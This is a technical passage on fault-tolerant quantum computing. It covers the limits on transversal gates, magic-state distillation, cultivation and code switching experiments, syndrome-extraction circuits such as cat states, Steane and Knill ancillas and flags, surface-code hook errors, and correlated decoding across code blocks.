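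DP = PDP = α₁PH₁P + … + αₙPHₙP = (α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ)P.

Each term in D acts like a small error on one qubit, and the code is designed to remove the effect of such errors. D therefore multiplies every encoded state by the same number, and U(ε) adds the same phase to all of them, which no measurement can detect.

Transversal gates therefore cannot change the encoded data gradually. Gates with different effects on the data are isolated from one another, and there can be only finitely many of these effects, because infinitely many would have to crowd together somewhere in the closed and bounded set of one-qubit gate combinations. Running transversal gates in sequence adds no new effects, because the product of two with the same grouping is also transversal and so already on the finite list. Hadamard and T gates, by contrast, can be combined to produce infinitely many different operations. For several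 blocks, the proof treats each group of corresponding qubits as one large component. An error in that component damages at most one qubit per block, which the code can detect.

The three-qubit repetition code shows that the limit on transversal gates depends on the code detecting every kind of error. Turning the phase of its first qubit by an angle θ changes α|000⟩ + β|111⟩ into α|000⟩ + e^(iθ)β|111⟩, which is a transversal encoded rotation by any chosen angle. This works only because the code can't detect phase errors, so a stray rotation of the same qubit would alter the data just as easily. Sanders (2024), in *Universal transversal gates*, likewise shows that the theorem does not hold for a general error model. The limit does not affect classical machines, because NAND gates alone can build any classical circuit and von Neumann's bundles apply them wire by wire.

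A code can also escape the theorem by correcting errors only approximately. *A new approximate Eastin-Knill theorem* (Alexander, 2025) gives an example in which 100 three-level components store one qubit and allow a universal set of transversal gates. The code recovers from the loss of one component with an error probability of 0.5%, far above the 10⁻⁹ or less that large computations may need.

### Several encoded qubits in one block

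Transversal gates can implement the whole Clifford group on the Steane code, which has one encoded qubit per block. Codes with several encoded qubits per block need fewer physical qubits for each. However, Chakraborty and Gottesman (2026) proved in *No-Go Theorem on Fault Tolerant Gadgets for Multiple Logical Qubits* that implementing the whole group on a block with k encoded qubits requires physical gates that act within groups of at least k of its physical qubits. Ordinary transversal gates therefore can't implement the whole group for two or more encoded qubits, and fold-transversal gates, which act on pairs, can't for three or more. A gate on a group of k qubits can spread one error to all of them.

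The case of two encoded qubits shows how the proof works. Any one-qubit Clifford gate restores the original state, up to an overall phase, after one, two, three or four uses, so twelve uses also have no effect. The same is true of a layer of these gates, and therefore of the encoded gate the layer performs. But the Bell gate, a two-qubit Clifford gate, has a cycle of five, ignoring leftover X and Z gates. Twelve uses of it are equivalent to two, which do have an effect, so no layer of one-qubit Clifford gates can perform it. The argument extends to any larger number k of encoded qubits because, by a result in number theory, there is a prime cycle length that first becomes possible with k qubits, such as seven for k = 3.

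Relabelling can produce a cycle of five by moving five qubits round a ring. Chakraborty and Gottesman use a separate argument to show that relabelling combined with one-qubit Clifford gates still can't supply the whole group for more than one encoded qubit.

These results concern stabilizer codes, the large family whose checks are products of X, Y and Z operators, and assume that every physical gate is a Clifford gate. It is not known whether other physical gates could help. The result on groups also assumes that all gates use the same grouping of the qubits. Berthusen and colleagues' code, which has two encoded qubits, doesn't contradict that result because it combines relabelling with gates on pairs.

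Changing the grouping between gates removes the obstacle. Tansuwannont and colleagues construct codes that obtain every Clifford gate from sequences of transversal and fold-transversal gates with different pairings. One of these codes holds 20 encoded qubits in 64 physical ones at distance 8. *Constant-rate quantum codes with low-weight stabilizers and full logical Clifford actions* (2026) pursues the same goal for codes whose ratio of encoded to physical qubits stays constant as they grow. In Tansuwannont and colleagues' family, some gates need longer sequences as the code grows, with correction steps in between so that errors from one pairing don't spread through the next.

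None of this supplies the T gate.

### Applying a gate by using up a state

Eastin and Knill's theorem covers gates but not measurements, so the standard solution uses measurement to get around it. The circuit prepares an extra qubit in a magic state, |0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩ (again ignoring normalization), and uses it up to apply a T gate to the data.

Write ω for e^(iπ/4), and let the data be α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. A CNOT from the data to the magic state gives

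α|0⟩(|0⟩ + ω|1⟩) + β|1⟩(|1⟩ + ω|0⟩),

with the data qubit written first. The circuit then measures the second qubit. If the result is 0, the data are in the state α|0⟩ + ωβ|1⟩, which is what a T gate would have produced. If the result is 1, they are in the state ωα|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Apart from an overall phase this is α|0⟩ + ω⁻¹β|1⟩, where the phase has turned the wrong way. An S gate multiplies |1⟩ by ω² and puts it right. The result of the measurement is random and reveals nothing about α or β.

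In the fault-tolerant version, each qubit is encoded in a block of the Steane code. The CNOT and the S gate are then transversal, and measuring all seven qubits of a block and doing a classical calculation gives the encoded result. The only difficult part left is preparing the magic state, which the circuit can do before it involves the data.

Errors in the magic state reach the data. If it has an encoded Z error, it is |0⟩ − ω|1⟩, and the data end up as α|0⟩ − ωβ|1⟩. This is a valid encoded state, so no later check can detect the logical error. Even with perfect Clifford gates, the encoded T gate is only as reliable as the magic state it uses. But a magic state holds no data and is always meant to be the same known state, so the machine can test it, discard it if it fails, and make another. Discarding a damaged data block would mean losing the computation.

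*Early Fault-Tolerant Magic State Synthesis and Spacetime Efficient Analog Rotations* (Garner, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for making magic states in a separate part of the machine, called a factory. Most factories need frequent retries, and keeping finished states in a queue until a gate needs one prevents those retries from holding up the computation.

### Fifteen poor states for one good one

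The oldest way to get good magic states is distillation, which starts with many noisy ones. A machine can make each noisy state by preparing a single physical qubit in the magic state and expanding it into a code block. This step, called injection, is not fault-tolerant, so one fault can ruin the encoded state.

Bravyi and Kitaev's 15-to-1 scheme uses the Reed–Muller code, which has a transversal T gate, to test noisy magic states. The circuit treats fifteen encoded qubits as the components of one Reed–Muller block in the encoded state |0⟩ + |1⟩. It applies a T-type gate to each of the fifteen, using up one noisy magic state per gate. If no errors occur, the block now holds an encoded magic state. The circuit then measures the code's checks and discards everything if any check detects an error. Otherwise, it undoes the outer encoding and keeps the one remaining qubit.

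Suppose each noisy state is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. We can turn any kind of noise into Z errors by randomly choosing whether to apply a Clifford gate that leaves perfect magic states unchanged, so each wrong state puts a Z error on one of the fifteen components. Number the components from 1 to 15 in binary, from 0001 to 1111. The syndrome is the sum of the numbers of the wrong components, bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. A single error is always detected because its number is never 0000, and two errors are always detected because their numbers differ and so can't cancel. Three errors go undetected if the third number equals the sum of the other two.

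There are 15 × 14 ways to choose two components in order, and each choice fixes the third. Every triple appears six times in this count, so 15 × 14 / 6 = 35 different triples escape detection, and all of them cause a logical error. For small p, the error of the surviving state is therefore

p′ ≈ 35p³.

With p = 10⁻³, that is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. About 1.5% of attempts fail the test, since any of the fifteen inputs may be wrong. A second round with fifteen of the improved states would lower the figure to about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹, but would use at least 225 noisy states to produce one good state.

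The formula multiplies three probabilities, so it fails if one event can spoil several input states in a matching pattern. It also assumes that the Clifford gates and the checks are perfect. In practice, they too must be encoded, well enough to fail less often than the target error rate. Distillation therefore takes many physical qubits, because each of the fifteen components is a whole block of them.

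The error rate required of magic states depends on the task. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key requires an error of about 10⁻¹⁰, while some simulations and optimization problems need only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, according to *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, 2025). Distillation experiments are far from either level. *Experimental demonstration of high-fidelity logical magic states from code switching* (Daguerre, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2024 demonstration on neutral atoms that reached an error of 0.6% and kept 1% of its attempts.

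### Cultivation and code switching

Cultivation improves a single magic state instead of combining many. It uses the state cos(π/8)|0⟩ + sin(π/8)|1⟩, which a Hadamard gate leaves unchanged and Clifford gates can convert into the magic state above. An error would replace it with the orthogonal state, which changes sign under a Hadamard. Measuring the encoded Hadamard therefore distinguishes the two states, and the Steane code makes this measurement practical because its Hadamard is transversal.

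Rosenfeld and colleagues carried this out on Google's Willow processor. They injected a noisy state into a Steane block and used helper qubits to measure the encoded Hadamard. They then ran the measuring circuit in reverse, which restored the block, measured the Hadamard a second time and exposed errors on the helpers. They abandoned the attempt if they detected any error. With injection alone the error was 0.44%, and cultivation reduced it about fortyfold, to roughly 10⁻⁴. When they left out the ordinary rounds of error checking between these steps, the error rose about a hundredfold, because a single fault could then cause a logical error. The extra 30 two-qubit gates and six measurements in each round therefore prevented far more errors than they introduced.

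In *Magic state cultivation with lattice-surgery escape on superconducting hardware*, Liao, Schutzman and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same circuit on an IBM Nighthawk processor. Of the 300,462 states that passed every test, six were wrong, an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to newer hardware.

Code switching uses two codes chosen so that every gate needed is transversal in at least one of them. Daguerre and colleagues prepared a Reed–Muller block, applied its transversal T gate, and moved the result into a smaller Steane block, where the Clifford gates are transversal. The transfer used seven CNOTs, from seven qubits of the Reed–Muller block to the seven qubits of the Steane block, and a measurement of the Reed–Muller block. Neither code had to be universal on its own, so the Eastin–Knill theorem did not apply. The resulting magic state had less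 than half the error of a physical two-qubit gate on the same machine.

Dasu, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking even with magic*, measured an encoded Hadamard on a smaller scale, using eight ions. Their six-qubit code can detect one error but not correct it. Leaving out the Hadamard test and a later round of error detection made the states about ten times worse. They then used the tested states to build an encoded controlled-Hadamard, a gate outside the Clifford group. Its error was at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with at least 10⁻³ for the physical gate.

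| Experiment | Machine | Method | Error of the magic state | Attempts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasu and colleagues | Quantinuum H1-1, trapped ions | Hadamard test, distance 2 | at most 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 85% |
| Daguerre and colleagues | Quantinuum H2-1, trapped ions | code switching, distance 3 | at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 83% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Google Willow, superconducting | cultivation, distance 3 | about 10⁻⁴ | 8% |
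| Liao and colleagues | IBM Nighthawk, superconducting | cultivation, distance 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 25% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The two cultivation experiments also discarded runs when an error appeared in the extra rounds needed to measure the state's quality, so a working factory would keep more than 8% or 25% of its runs. Daguerre and colleagues corrected errors in their final readout. When they instead discarded the runs with these errors, their bound fell to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

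### From the factory to the data

A magic state that has passed its tests must move into a larger code before the computation uses it, because the Steane block is too small to protect it for long. Liao and colleagues transferred theirs to a distance-5 surface code by lattice surgery, which joins two neighbouring blocks through a shared measurement. One wrong reading of that measurement would go unnoticed, so they repeated it three times. After ten rounds of checks, the state was still more than 99% accurate, but only if they kept just the most trustworthy 5% of runs. The error had grown from two in 100,000 to somewhat under one in a hundred, so on this hardware, moving and storing a magic state now adds far more error than making one.

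Using several magic states together is even harder. Garner and colleagues combined three cultivated states on another Nighthawk processor, using transversal Hadamards in between and S corrections that depended on measurements made during the run. The individual states had errors of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the combined state was only 91% accurate, even after the researchers discarded runs with detected errors. They expect a single complete factory, which would also grow states into a larger code and distill them, to need thousands of qubits. Berthusen and colleagues have tested a connection through which magic states could pass from a surface code into their 20-qubit code, but they have not yet sent one through it. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes the newer idea of making many magic states at once in a block that holds many encoded qubits.

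All these methods test the risky part before it touches the data, so a failed test doesn't force the computation to restart. Suppose a computation needs ten magic states, and one in ten attempts to make a state passes the test. If the machine makes and tests each state separately, it needs about 100 attempts. If it made the states during the computation and had to start again whenever one failed, only one run in ten billion would succeed.

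Dasu and colleagues point out that their protocol does not protect against leakage, in which an ion leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1. They had a way to detect leakage but left it out because, at these error rates, the detection circuit would have added significant noise.

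## Checking for errors without spreading them

The machine has to find and remove errors as well as apply gates. A check must combine information from several qubits in one block, and the simplest way to do this is to connect them all to one shared qubit, which transversal gates never do.

### One ancilla for four qubits

The check X₁X₂X₃X₄, for example, tests whether flipping four particular qubits together leaves the state unchanged, as it should, or reverses its sign. A Z error on any one of the four reverses the sign, so this check detects Z errors. The simplest circuit prepares an ancilla in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ and uses it as the control of four CNOTs, one to each data qubit. The CNOTs flip the data qubits only in the |1⟩ part, so a reversed sign turns the ancilla into |0⟩ − |1⟩. A Hadamard followed by a measurement distinguishes the two ancilla states.

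An X fault on the ancilla swaps its |0⟩ and |1⟩, so each later CNOT flips its target when it shouldn't and fails to when it should. The damage depends on when the fault occurs.

| Time of the X fault | Errors on the data | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| before the first CNOT | X₁X₂X₃X₄ | no error |
| after the first | X₂X₃X₄ | X₁ |
| after the second | X₃X₄ | two errors |
| after the third | X₄ | one error |

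The equivalences hold because flipping all four qubits has no effect on a valid state, so flipping three has the same effect as flipping only the remaining one. *AlphaSyndrome* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a fault of this kind never damages more than half of the qubits in a check. The pair X₃X₄ is called a hook error because it comes from an ancilla fault that spreads to several data qubits. The check's result does not reveal the fault, because an X fault changes neither |0⟩ + |1⟩ nor |0⟩ − |1⟩, apart from an overall phase.

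A single hook error can cause a logical error in the seven-qubit Steane code. Suppose the circuit measures the check on qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7 in that order, and a fault halfway through leaves X errors on qubits 6 and 7. Their combined syndrome is the bitwise sum of 110 and 111, which is 001, so the correction flips qubit 1. The flips on qubits 1, 6 and 7 together form an encoded X, which is a logical error. Reordering the gates would not help, because any two X errors in this code have the same syndrome as an error on some third qubit.

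### Shor's cat states

Peter Shor's remedy is to give each data qubit its own ancilla, so that an X fault on one ancilla can reach only one data qubit. The four ancillas start in the entangled state |0000⟩ + |1111⟩, called a cat state, and each controls one CNOT. Together they act on the data as the single ancilla did, because all four flips happen in the |1111⟩ part and none in the |0000⟩ part. The result of the check again appears as a sign, |0000⟩ ± |1111⟩. After a Hadamard on each ancilla, a plus sign gives only strings with an even number of 1s and a minus sign only strings with an odd number, so the machine measures all four and counts the 1s to determine the sign.

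But the circuit that makes the cat state can spread errors too. If it uses a chain of CNOTs, each from one qubit to the next, an X fault in the middle can produce |0011⟩ + |1100⟩. Using this state would put X errors on data qubits 3 and 4, as before. The circuit therefore uses a fifth ancilla to test whether the first and last qubits of the cat state agree, and discards the state if they don't. The test can also go wrong, but its ancilla can pass only Z errors back to the cat state. These don't spread to the data during an X check, although they do corrupt the check's result.

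A single Z error on any ancilla reverses the sign and gives the wrong answer. If each of m ancillas has a Z error with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^m. Gottesman notes that once mp is close to 1, the result is almost random, so Shor's method suits codes with small checks.

### Why one reading is not enough

Even without hook errors, a single reading of the syndrome can identify the wrong qubit. Suppose qubit 7 of a Steane block suffers an X error between the first and second of the three checks for X errors. The first check gives 0 and the other two give 1, so the syndrome is 011, which points to qubit 3. Flipping qubit 3 then leaves the block with two errors from a single fault.

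The machine has to repeat the whole set of checks. Reading the first check three times before moving on to the second would not help, because all three readings would have been correct when the machine took them. In Gottesman's version, the machine looks for t + 1 identical syndromes in a row, where t is the number of errors the code corrects. With at most t faults, at least one of those syndromes was read without a fault. In the worst case, each fault interrupts a run of t matching syndromes, which uses up t(t + 1) rounds, and the next t + 1 rounds must then agree. So (t + 1)² rounds are always enough, which means 4 for a distance-3 code and 25 for distance 9. Gottesman chose this rule because it is easy to analyse, and expects cleverer rules to need far fewer rounds.

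The correction needs no gates. The machine can keep a classical record, called the Pauli frame, of the required flips and account for them when it interprets later measurements.

### Ancillas as large as the data

Andrew Steane's method uses a whole encoded block as the ancilla. To find X errors in a Steane-code block, the machine prepares another block in the encoded state |0⟩ + |1⟩ and applies a transversal CNOT from the data to this ancilla block. A CNOT onto this state leaves the encoded data unchanged, but the physical CNOTs copy every X error to the ancilla qubit with the same number. The machine then measures all seven ancilla qubits, which gives a random codeword with one flipped bit for each X error. An ordinary computer calculates from this string the three parities that make up the syndrome. To find Z errors, the machine prepares another ancilla block in the encoded state |0⟩ and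 uses it as the control, so that the CNOTs copy the Z errors to it.

Repetition is unnecessary here. If qubit 5 of the ancilla block has a stray X error, the fifth bit of the string is wrong, and the machine flips data qubit 5, which had no error. This leaves one error, which the next round can remove. The fault at position 5 affects only position 5, whereas in Shor's method one wrong bit in the syndrome can make the machine correct the wrong qubit.

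The hard part is preparing the ancilla block, because its Z errors pass to the data through the CNOTs. The machine must therefore test the block before using it, as with magic states. The method also works only for codes in which every check consists entirely of X's or entirely of Z's.

Emanuel Knill's method removes this restriction and needs only one CNOT per data qubit. It moves the encoded data to fresh qubits by teleportation. Start with the unencoded version, in which the data qubit is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and two ancillas share the state |00⟩ + |11⟩. A CNOT from the data to the first ancilla gives

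α|0⟩(|00⟩ + |11⟩) + β|1⟩(|10⟩ + |01⟩).

If the first ancilla reads 0, the remaining two qubits are in the state α|00⟩ + β|11⟩, with the old data qubit written first. Applying a Hadamard to the old qubit and measuring it leaves the last qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ or α|0⟩ − β|1⟩, depending on the result. If the first ancilla reads 1, the last qubit also needs an X. The two results therefore determine which of X and Z to apply to recover the original state.

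In the fault-tolerant version, each of the three qubits is an encoded block, and the CNOT and the measurements are transversal. The physical measurement results contain both the syndrome and the two encoded results that the teleportation needs. The machine uses the syndrome to correct the encoded results, then discards the old data block along with its errors and any leaked qubits.

### Flag qubits

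Shor's, Steane's and Knill's methods prevent one ancilla fault from damaging several data qubits. Chao and Reichardt (2017), in *Quantum error correction with only two extra qubits*, allow the damage but detect it. They add a second ancilla, the flag, which starts in |0⟩. In an X check, the first ancilla controls a CNOT to the flag after its first data gate and another before its last. If nothing fails, the two CNOTs cancel and the flag reads 0. An X fault on the first ancilla between the two CNOTs flips the flag only once, so the flag reads 1.

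If a single fault raises the flag during the check on qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7 of the Steane code, only four patterns of X errors are possible.

| X errors on the data | Syndrome |
|---|---|
| none | 000 |
| qubit 7 | 111 |
| qubits 6 and 7 | 001 |
| qubits 5, 6 and 7, equivalent to qubit 4 | 100 |

All four syndromes are different. Without a flag, 001 means an error on qubit 1, but after a raised flag it means errors on qubits 6 and 7, and the machine corrects both. It can read this second syndrome with ordinary one-ancilla circuits, because a fault has already happened and a distance-3 code is not required to tolerate another. If the flag stays at 0 but a check detects an error, the machine also measures all the checks again before it corrects anything, in case the error arrived partway through.

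For larger checks, the gates must be ordered so that the possible errors remain distinguishable. Chao and Reichardt found suitable orders for a family of codes, including one that protects seven encoded qubits with 15 physical ones, or 17 counting the two ancillas.

### What each method costs

The table compares methods for measuring all six checks of the Steane code once. The minimum numbers of ancillas for the four fault-tolerant methods come from Chao and Reichardt, and the gate counts follow from the circuits. Each step is one layer of CNOTs, and the step counts exclude the time to prepare and measure ancillas.

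| Method | Ancillas | CNOTs on the data | Steps | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ancilla, not fault-tolerant | 1 | 24 | 24 | yes |
| Flags | 2 | 24 | 36 | only after a flag or a reported error |
| Shor | 5 | 24 | 6 | yes |
| Steane | 7 | 14 | 2 | no |
| Knill | 14 | 7 | 1 | no |

The minimum qubit count can be misleading. *Flag fault-tolerant error correction with arbitrary distance codes* (2017) reports that Steane's method gave the lowest logical error rates of the schemes compared, but required at least 35 qubits. This is more than the minimum, presumably because it includes the blocks needed to test the ancillas.

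Chao and Reichardt simulated at least a million rounds of correction at each fault rate. For the seven-qubit Steane code, flags did only slightly better than Shor's and Steane's methods. For the 15-qubit code, Steane's method did best. But their simulations assumed that waiting qubits don't decay, which favours the slowest method. By contrast, *Fault-tolerant correction-ready encoding* (2025) reported about half as many logical errors for the seven-qubit code with Steane's method as with a flag-based one. Steane's method therefore seems better where qubits are plentiful or decay quickly, and flags where qubits are scarce.

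Some circuits compromise between the two. Chao and Reichardt describe one that measures three checks at once with a shared flag, using four ancillas and 15 CNOTs, compared with seven ancillas and 25 CNOTs for Steane's method. Unlike Steane's results, some of its results need to be confirmed by another reading. *Fault-tolerant quantum error correction for Steane's seven-qubit color code* (Reichardt, 2018) develops this idea into circuits in which the ancillas of different checks flag one another's faults. These circuits are as fast as Steane's method and use fewer qubits.

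*Fault-Tolerant Cut-Cat State Syndrome Extraction for Quantum Codes* (Forlivesi, Valentini and Chiani, 2026) describes a scheme for codes with larger checks in which each qubit of a cat state interacts with two data qubits. This allows hook errors, which the circuit detects by comparing neighbouring cat-state qubits. With fast qubit reset, the scheme needs less than half as many qubits at once as a full cat state. It also uses fewer two-qubit gates than flag-based methods as the code distance grows.

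### The order of gates in the surface code

Designers of surface codes usually do without these methods. They use one ancilla per check, accept hook errors, and order the gates so that the errors do little harm.

In the common rotated version of the code, the data qubits sit at the corners of the squares in a grid. Each square is a check on its four corners, and X checks and Z checks alternate like the colours of a chessboard. Suppose a line of d X errors from the top edge to the bottom makes an encoded X. A hook error on two side-by-side qubits covers only one row of that line, but if one qubit is above the other, a single fault covers two rows.

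The hook error affects the last two data qubits in the order. An X check that visits its corners row by row, in the shape of a Z, is safe here because it ends with two qubits side by side. Going column by column, in the shape of an N, is unsafe because it ends with one qubit above the other. The Z checks need the opposite choice, because a line of Z errors runs from left to right. Neighbouring X and Z checks also share two data qubits, and both of these must interact with one check's ancilla before either interacts with the other's, or the checks will disturb each other's results.

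*Proxima* (2026) reports that, for a code of distance 5, a bad order lowers the smallest number of faults that can cause an undetected logical error from five to three. *Dense packing of the surface code* (2025) gives the number as two. The figures are compatible because the second counts faults that lead the decoder to make a wrong correction. Two hook errors put X errors on four of the five qubits in a line, and the decoder then flips the fifth, completing the line. With a good order, it takes three faults to make the decoder fail. At low fault rates, making the components ten times more reliable therefore reduces logical errors about a thousandfold with the good order, but only a hundredfold with the bad one.

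Choosing the order is easy for a single patch at rest. It is harder during lattice surgery, when patches join and separate and the edges change direction. Kishony and Fowler (2026), in *Surface code off-the-hook*, compare three approaches in simulations and calculations:

- A fixed bad order cuts the distance to about d/2.
- Reversing the order in every other round gives d − 1, whatever the starting order.
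- Their own diagonal order visits two opposite corners and then the other two. It keeps the full distance d because diagonal pairs of errors don't shorten any path between edges.

A mixture of N and Z orders takes seven time steps per round. The diagonal order takes six if the hardware can measure some qubits while it applies gates to others, and eight or nine if it cannot. *No More Hooks in the Surface Code* (2026) has the same goal of keeping the full distance for any layout with as few layers of gates as possible. Another option is the older, unrotated surface code. *Compare the Pair* (2024) reports that hook errors in this code never line up with a logical error, but the code needs nearly twice as many data qubits for the same distance.

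Ordering the gates is not always enough. One of Kishony and Fowler's lattice-surgery operations uses stretched checks, which connect distant qubits through a chain of three others. Hook errors in these checks reduce the distance from 2k + 1 to k + 1. Flags restore it, but only if the decoder accounts for what a raised flag implies about the data. The usual fast decoders, which match up pairs of failed checks, did not achieve the full distance even with the flags. A decoder that did was 1,000 to 10,000 times slower.

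The order also matters in codes with less regular layouts, where good orders are harder to find by hand. *PropHunt* (2026) describes a program that searches for them. In simulations with a physical fault rate of 0.1%, its circuits lowered logical error rates by a factor of 2.5 to 4 for codes with no known good order. In *Structure-Guided Synthesis of Low-Error Syndrome Extraction Circuits* (2026), Li, Hong and colleagues optimized circuits for 15 codes and kept the full distance in seven.

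### About d rounds

The surface code also needs repeated readings, because its decoder looks for changes from one round to the next. A data error changes a check's result from then on, while a wrong reading changes it for one round. But if a check gives the wrong result in every round of an operation, there is no change to detect. Over R rounds this takes R wrong readings, though a little more than half that number may be enough to mislead the decoder. When R equals the code distance d, wrong readings are about as unlikely to defeat the code as a line of data errors across the patch. More rounds would improve protection against wrong readings but expose the data to other faults for longer.

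Repeated rounds of checks are most necessary when the computation uses a check's result directly. Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, trace the convention of d rounds to operations such as lattice surgery, in which a product of check results is the outcome of the gate. They connected encoded qubits on a neutral-atom machine by lattice surgery and by transversal CNOTs, then added artificial errors to the recorded ancilla measurements. The error rose much faster with lattice surgery than with transversal CNOTs. The checks in the transversal version only have to remove errors, so the machine can use fewer rounds when the blocks are decoded jointly.

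Stability experiments measure how well repeating checks protects against wrong readings. They use a product of checks whose correct value is fixed in advance and count how often the decoded result is wrong. Below the threshold, the failure rate should fall exponentially with the number of rounds, as *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor* (2026) explains.

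### Single-shot codes

Extra checks can replace repeated rounds of checking. Combining the Steane code's three checks for X errors gives four more. For example, the check on qubits 4, 5, 6, 7 and the check on qubits 2, 3, 6, 7 combine into one on qubits 2, 3, 4, 5. Each qubit belongs to exactly four of the seven checks.

Suppose the machine measures all seven checks once. An X error present from the start changes four results, and the pattern identifies the qubit. A wrong reading changes only one result. An X error that occurs partway through changes some of the four results in its pattern, or all of them if it occurs early enough. The machine flips a qubit only if the results match a complete pattern, and otherwise waits for the next round. No single fault can then make it flip the wrong qubit, provided that cat states or flags handle hook errors.

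A single-shot code needs only one round of checks even at large distances, usually because its checks already contain redundancy of this kind. The three-dimensional toric code has this redundancy for one of the two types of error. Those errors make checks fail along closed loops, so a gap in a loop reveals a wrong reading. In the surface code, failed checks are isolated points, so a wrong reading looks like another failed check. The decoder of a single-shot code may close a gap along the wrong path, but this typically leaves only a few errors close together, which later rounds can remove. A four-dimensional toric code has closed loops for both types of error, but building one in ordinary space requires connections between distant qubits.

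## Errors that cross between blocks and how to trace them

Transversal gates keep errors from multiplying within a block but still copy them between blocks. In a long computation, one early error can reach many blocks. A decoder that treats each block separately ignores where those errors came from.

### One error in three blocks

In a circuit with three Steane blocks, A, B and C, an encoded CNOT acts from A to B, and then another acts from B to C. If qubit 3 of A has an X error before the first gate, the error spreads to qubit 3 of B and then to qubit 3 of C. All three blocks then have the syndrome 011, and error correction can repair qubit 3 in each.

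Now suppose an X error also occurs on qubit 5 of B, after B's CNOT with C. A and C still have the syndrome 011, but B's is now 110, the bitwise sum of 011 and 101. A decoder that uses only B's syndrome infers a single error on qubit 6 and flips that qubit. The flips on qubits 3, 5 and 6 form an encoded X, so the correction has caused a logical error.

Decoding the three syndromes together gives a different result. If the errors in each block arose separately, there were three faults, on qubit 3 of A, qubit 6 of B and qubit 3 of C. If A's error spread through the CNOTs, there were only two, on qubit 3 of A and qubit 5 of B. With a fault probability of 0.1%, two particular faults are about a thousand times more likely than three. A decoder that takes the CNOTs into account will therefore flip qubit 3 in every block and qubit 5 in B. This corrects both errors in B, although B's code can correct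 only one by itself.

From the syndromes of A and B alone, the decoder could not determine whether A's error came before the CNOT, with a second error on qubit 5 of B, or after the CNOT, with a second error on qubit 6, since both explanations require two faults. C's syndrome resolves the ambiguity because C's error on qubit 3 probably came from B.

### Decoding the blocks together

Cain, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated decoding of logical algorithms with transversal gates*, turn this reasoning into a general method. The decoder starts with a list of the faults that could happen in the circuit. It follows each one through the known gates and records which check results it would change, in any block. Given the actual syndromes, it then looks for the most probable set of faults that would produce them. If fault j has probability pⱼ, and Eⱼ is 1 when the fault is in the set and 0 when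 it is not, the decoder maximizes the product over all j of

pⱼ^(Eⱼ) · (1 − pⱼ)^(1−Eⱼ).

Cain and colleagues first simulated a single CNOT between two surface-code blocks, with perfect syndrome measurements. When all the errors came before the gate, the threshold was 10.1% with joint decoding and 4.9% with separate decoding. Separate decoding had about half the threshold because the target block has its own X errors plus those copied from the control, and the control block similarly gains extra Z errors from the target. When all the errors came after the gate, none had spread, and both methods had the same threshold.

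The simulations followed an experiment by Bluvstein, Evered and colleagues (2023), reported in *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays*. Their machine held up to 280 rubidium atoms in laser traps. To perform an encoded CNOT, they slid one block's grid of atoms into the other's and applied a laser pulse to all the pairs at once. They used this gate to entangle two encoded qubits at code distances from 3 to 7. The result got worse as the code distance grew when they decoded the blocks separately, but improved when they used correlated decoding. At distance 7, the encoded qubits showed the intended correlations about 95% of the time.

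The separate decoder failed partly because the researchers prepared the blocks with a single round of checks, which is not fault-tolerant beyond distance 3. They also measured the data immediately after the gate. A longer computation would need many noisy rounds of checks, which would probably lower the threshold.

The same experiment entangled four distance-3 blocks, where one physical error could cause failed checks in all four. The resulting state was 72% accurate with correlated decoding. Bluvstein and colleagues then discarded the half of the runs with the least probable sets of inferred faults, which raised the accuracy to about 90%. Discarding the runs with the most failed checks would have worked less well, because a run with failures in every block may have had only one fault.

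### Fewer rounds of checks

Separate decoding also slows the computation. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Constant-Time Logical Gates for Large-Scale Quantum Computation*, the machine has to find the errors in each block before a CNOT can copy them, which usually takes about d rounds of checks.

With correlated decoding, the machine can apply the next gate without waiting. A wrong reading before a CNOT will conflict with later readings in one or both blocks. The decoder accounts for how the gate relates these readings, so it can identify the mistake afterwards.

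Cain and colleagues tested this in simulations of four surface-code blocks going through 32 layers of random gates, with faults in the checks as well. With one round of checks per layer, the threshold was at least 0.87% for a decoder that finds the most probable set of faults exactly, and at least 0.56% for a faster, approximate one. They also looked for the combination of code size and number of rounds that needed the fewest resources at a physical fault rate of 0.1%. With the exact decoder, the best choice was one round for every four layers of gates. One round of checks contains four layers of physical CNOTs and an encoded CNOT contains one, so four encoded gates introduce about as much noise as one round of checks.

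In their 2025 experiment, Bluvstein and colleagues found an optimum of about three encoded CNOTs per round. With more frequent checks, the checks themselves add too much noise, and with less frequent ones, too many errors build up. Their data fit a model in which the error per encoded gate is proportional to

(a + N·b)^((d+1)/2) / N,

where N is the number of gates per round, a is the rate at which checks detect errors without the gates, and b is the increase from each gate. An encoded gate therefore has no single error rate, because its reliability depends on how many errors are already present.

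### Acting on a result before all the evidence is in

T gates make it harder to delay error correction. After the machine measures the block that held the magic state, it must decide whether to apply an S gate to the data. Because it has run so few rounds of checks by then, later syndromes may suggest that the measurement result it used was wrong.

This can happen because of how the machine prepares new blocks. To prepare the encoded state |0⟩ + |1⟩ in a surface code, it puts every physical qubit in |0⟩ + |1⟩. The Z checks then start with random values, and one noisy round isn't enough to establish them reliably.

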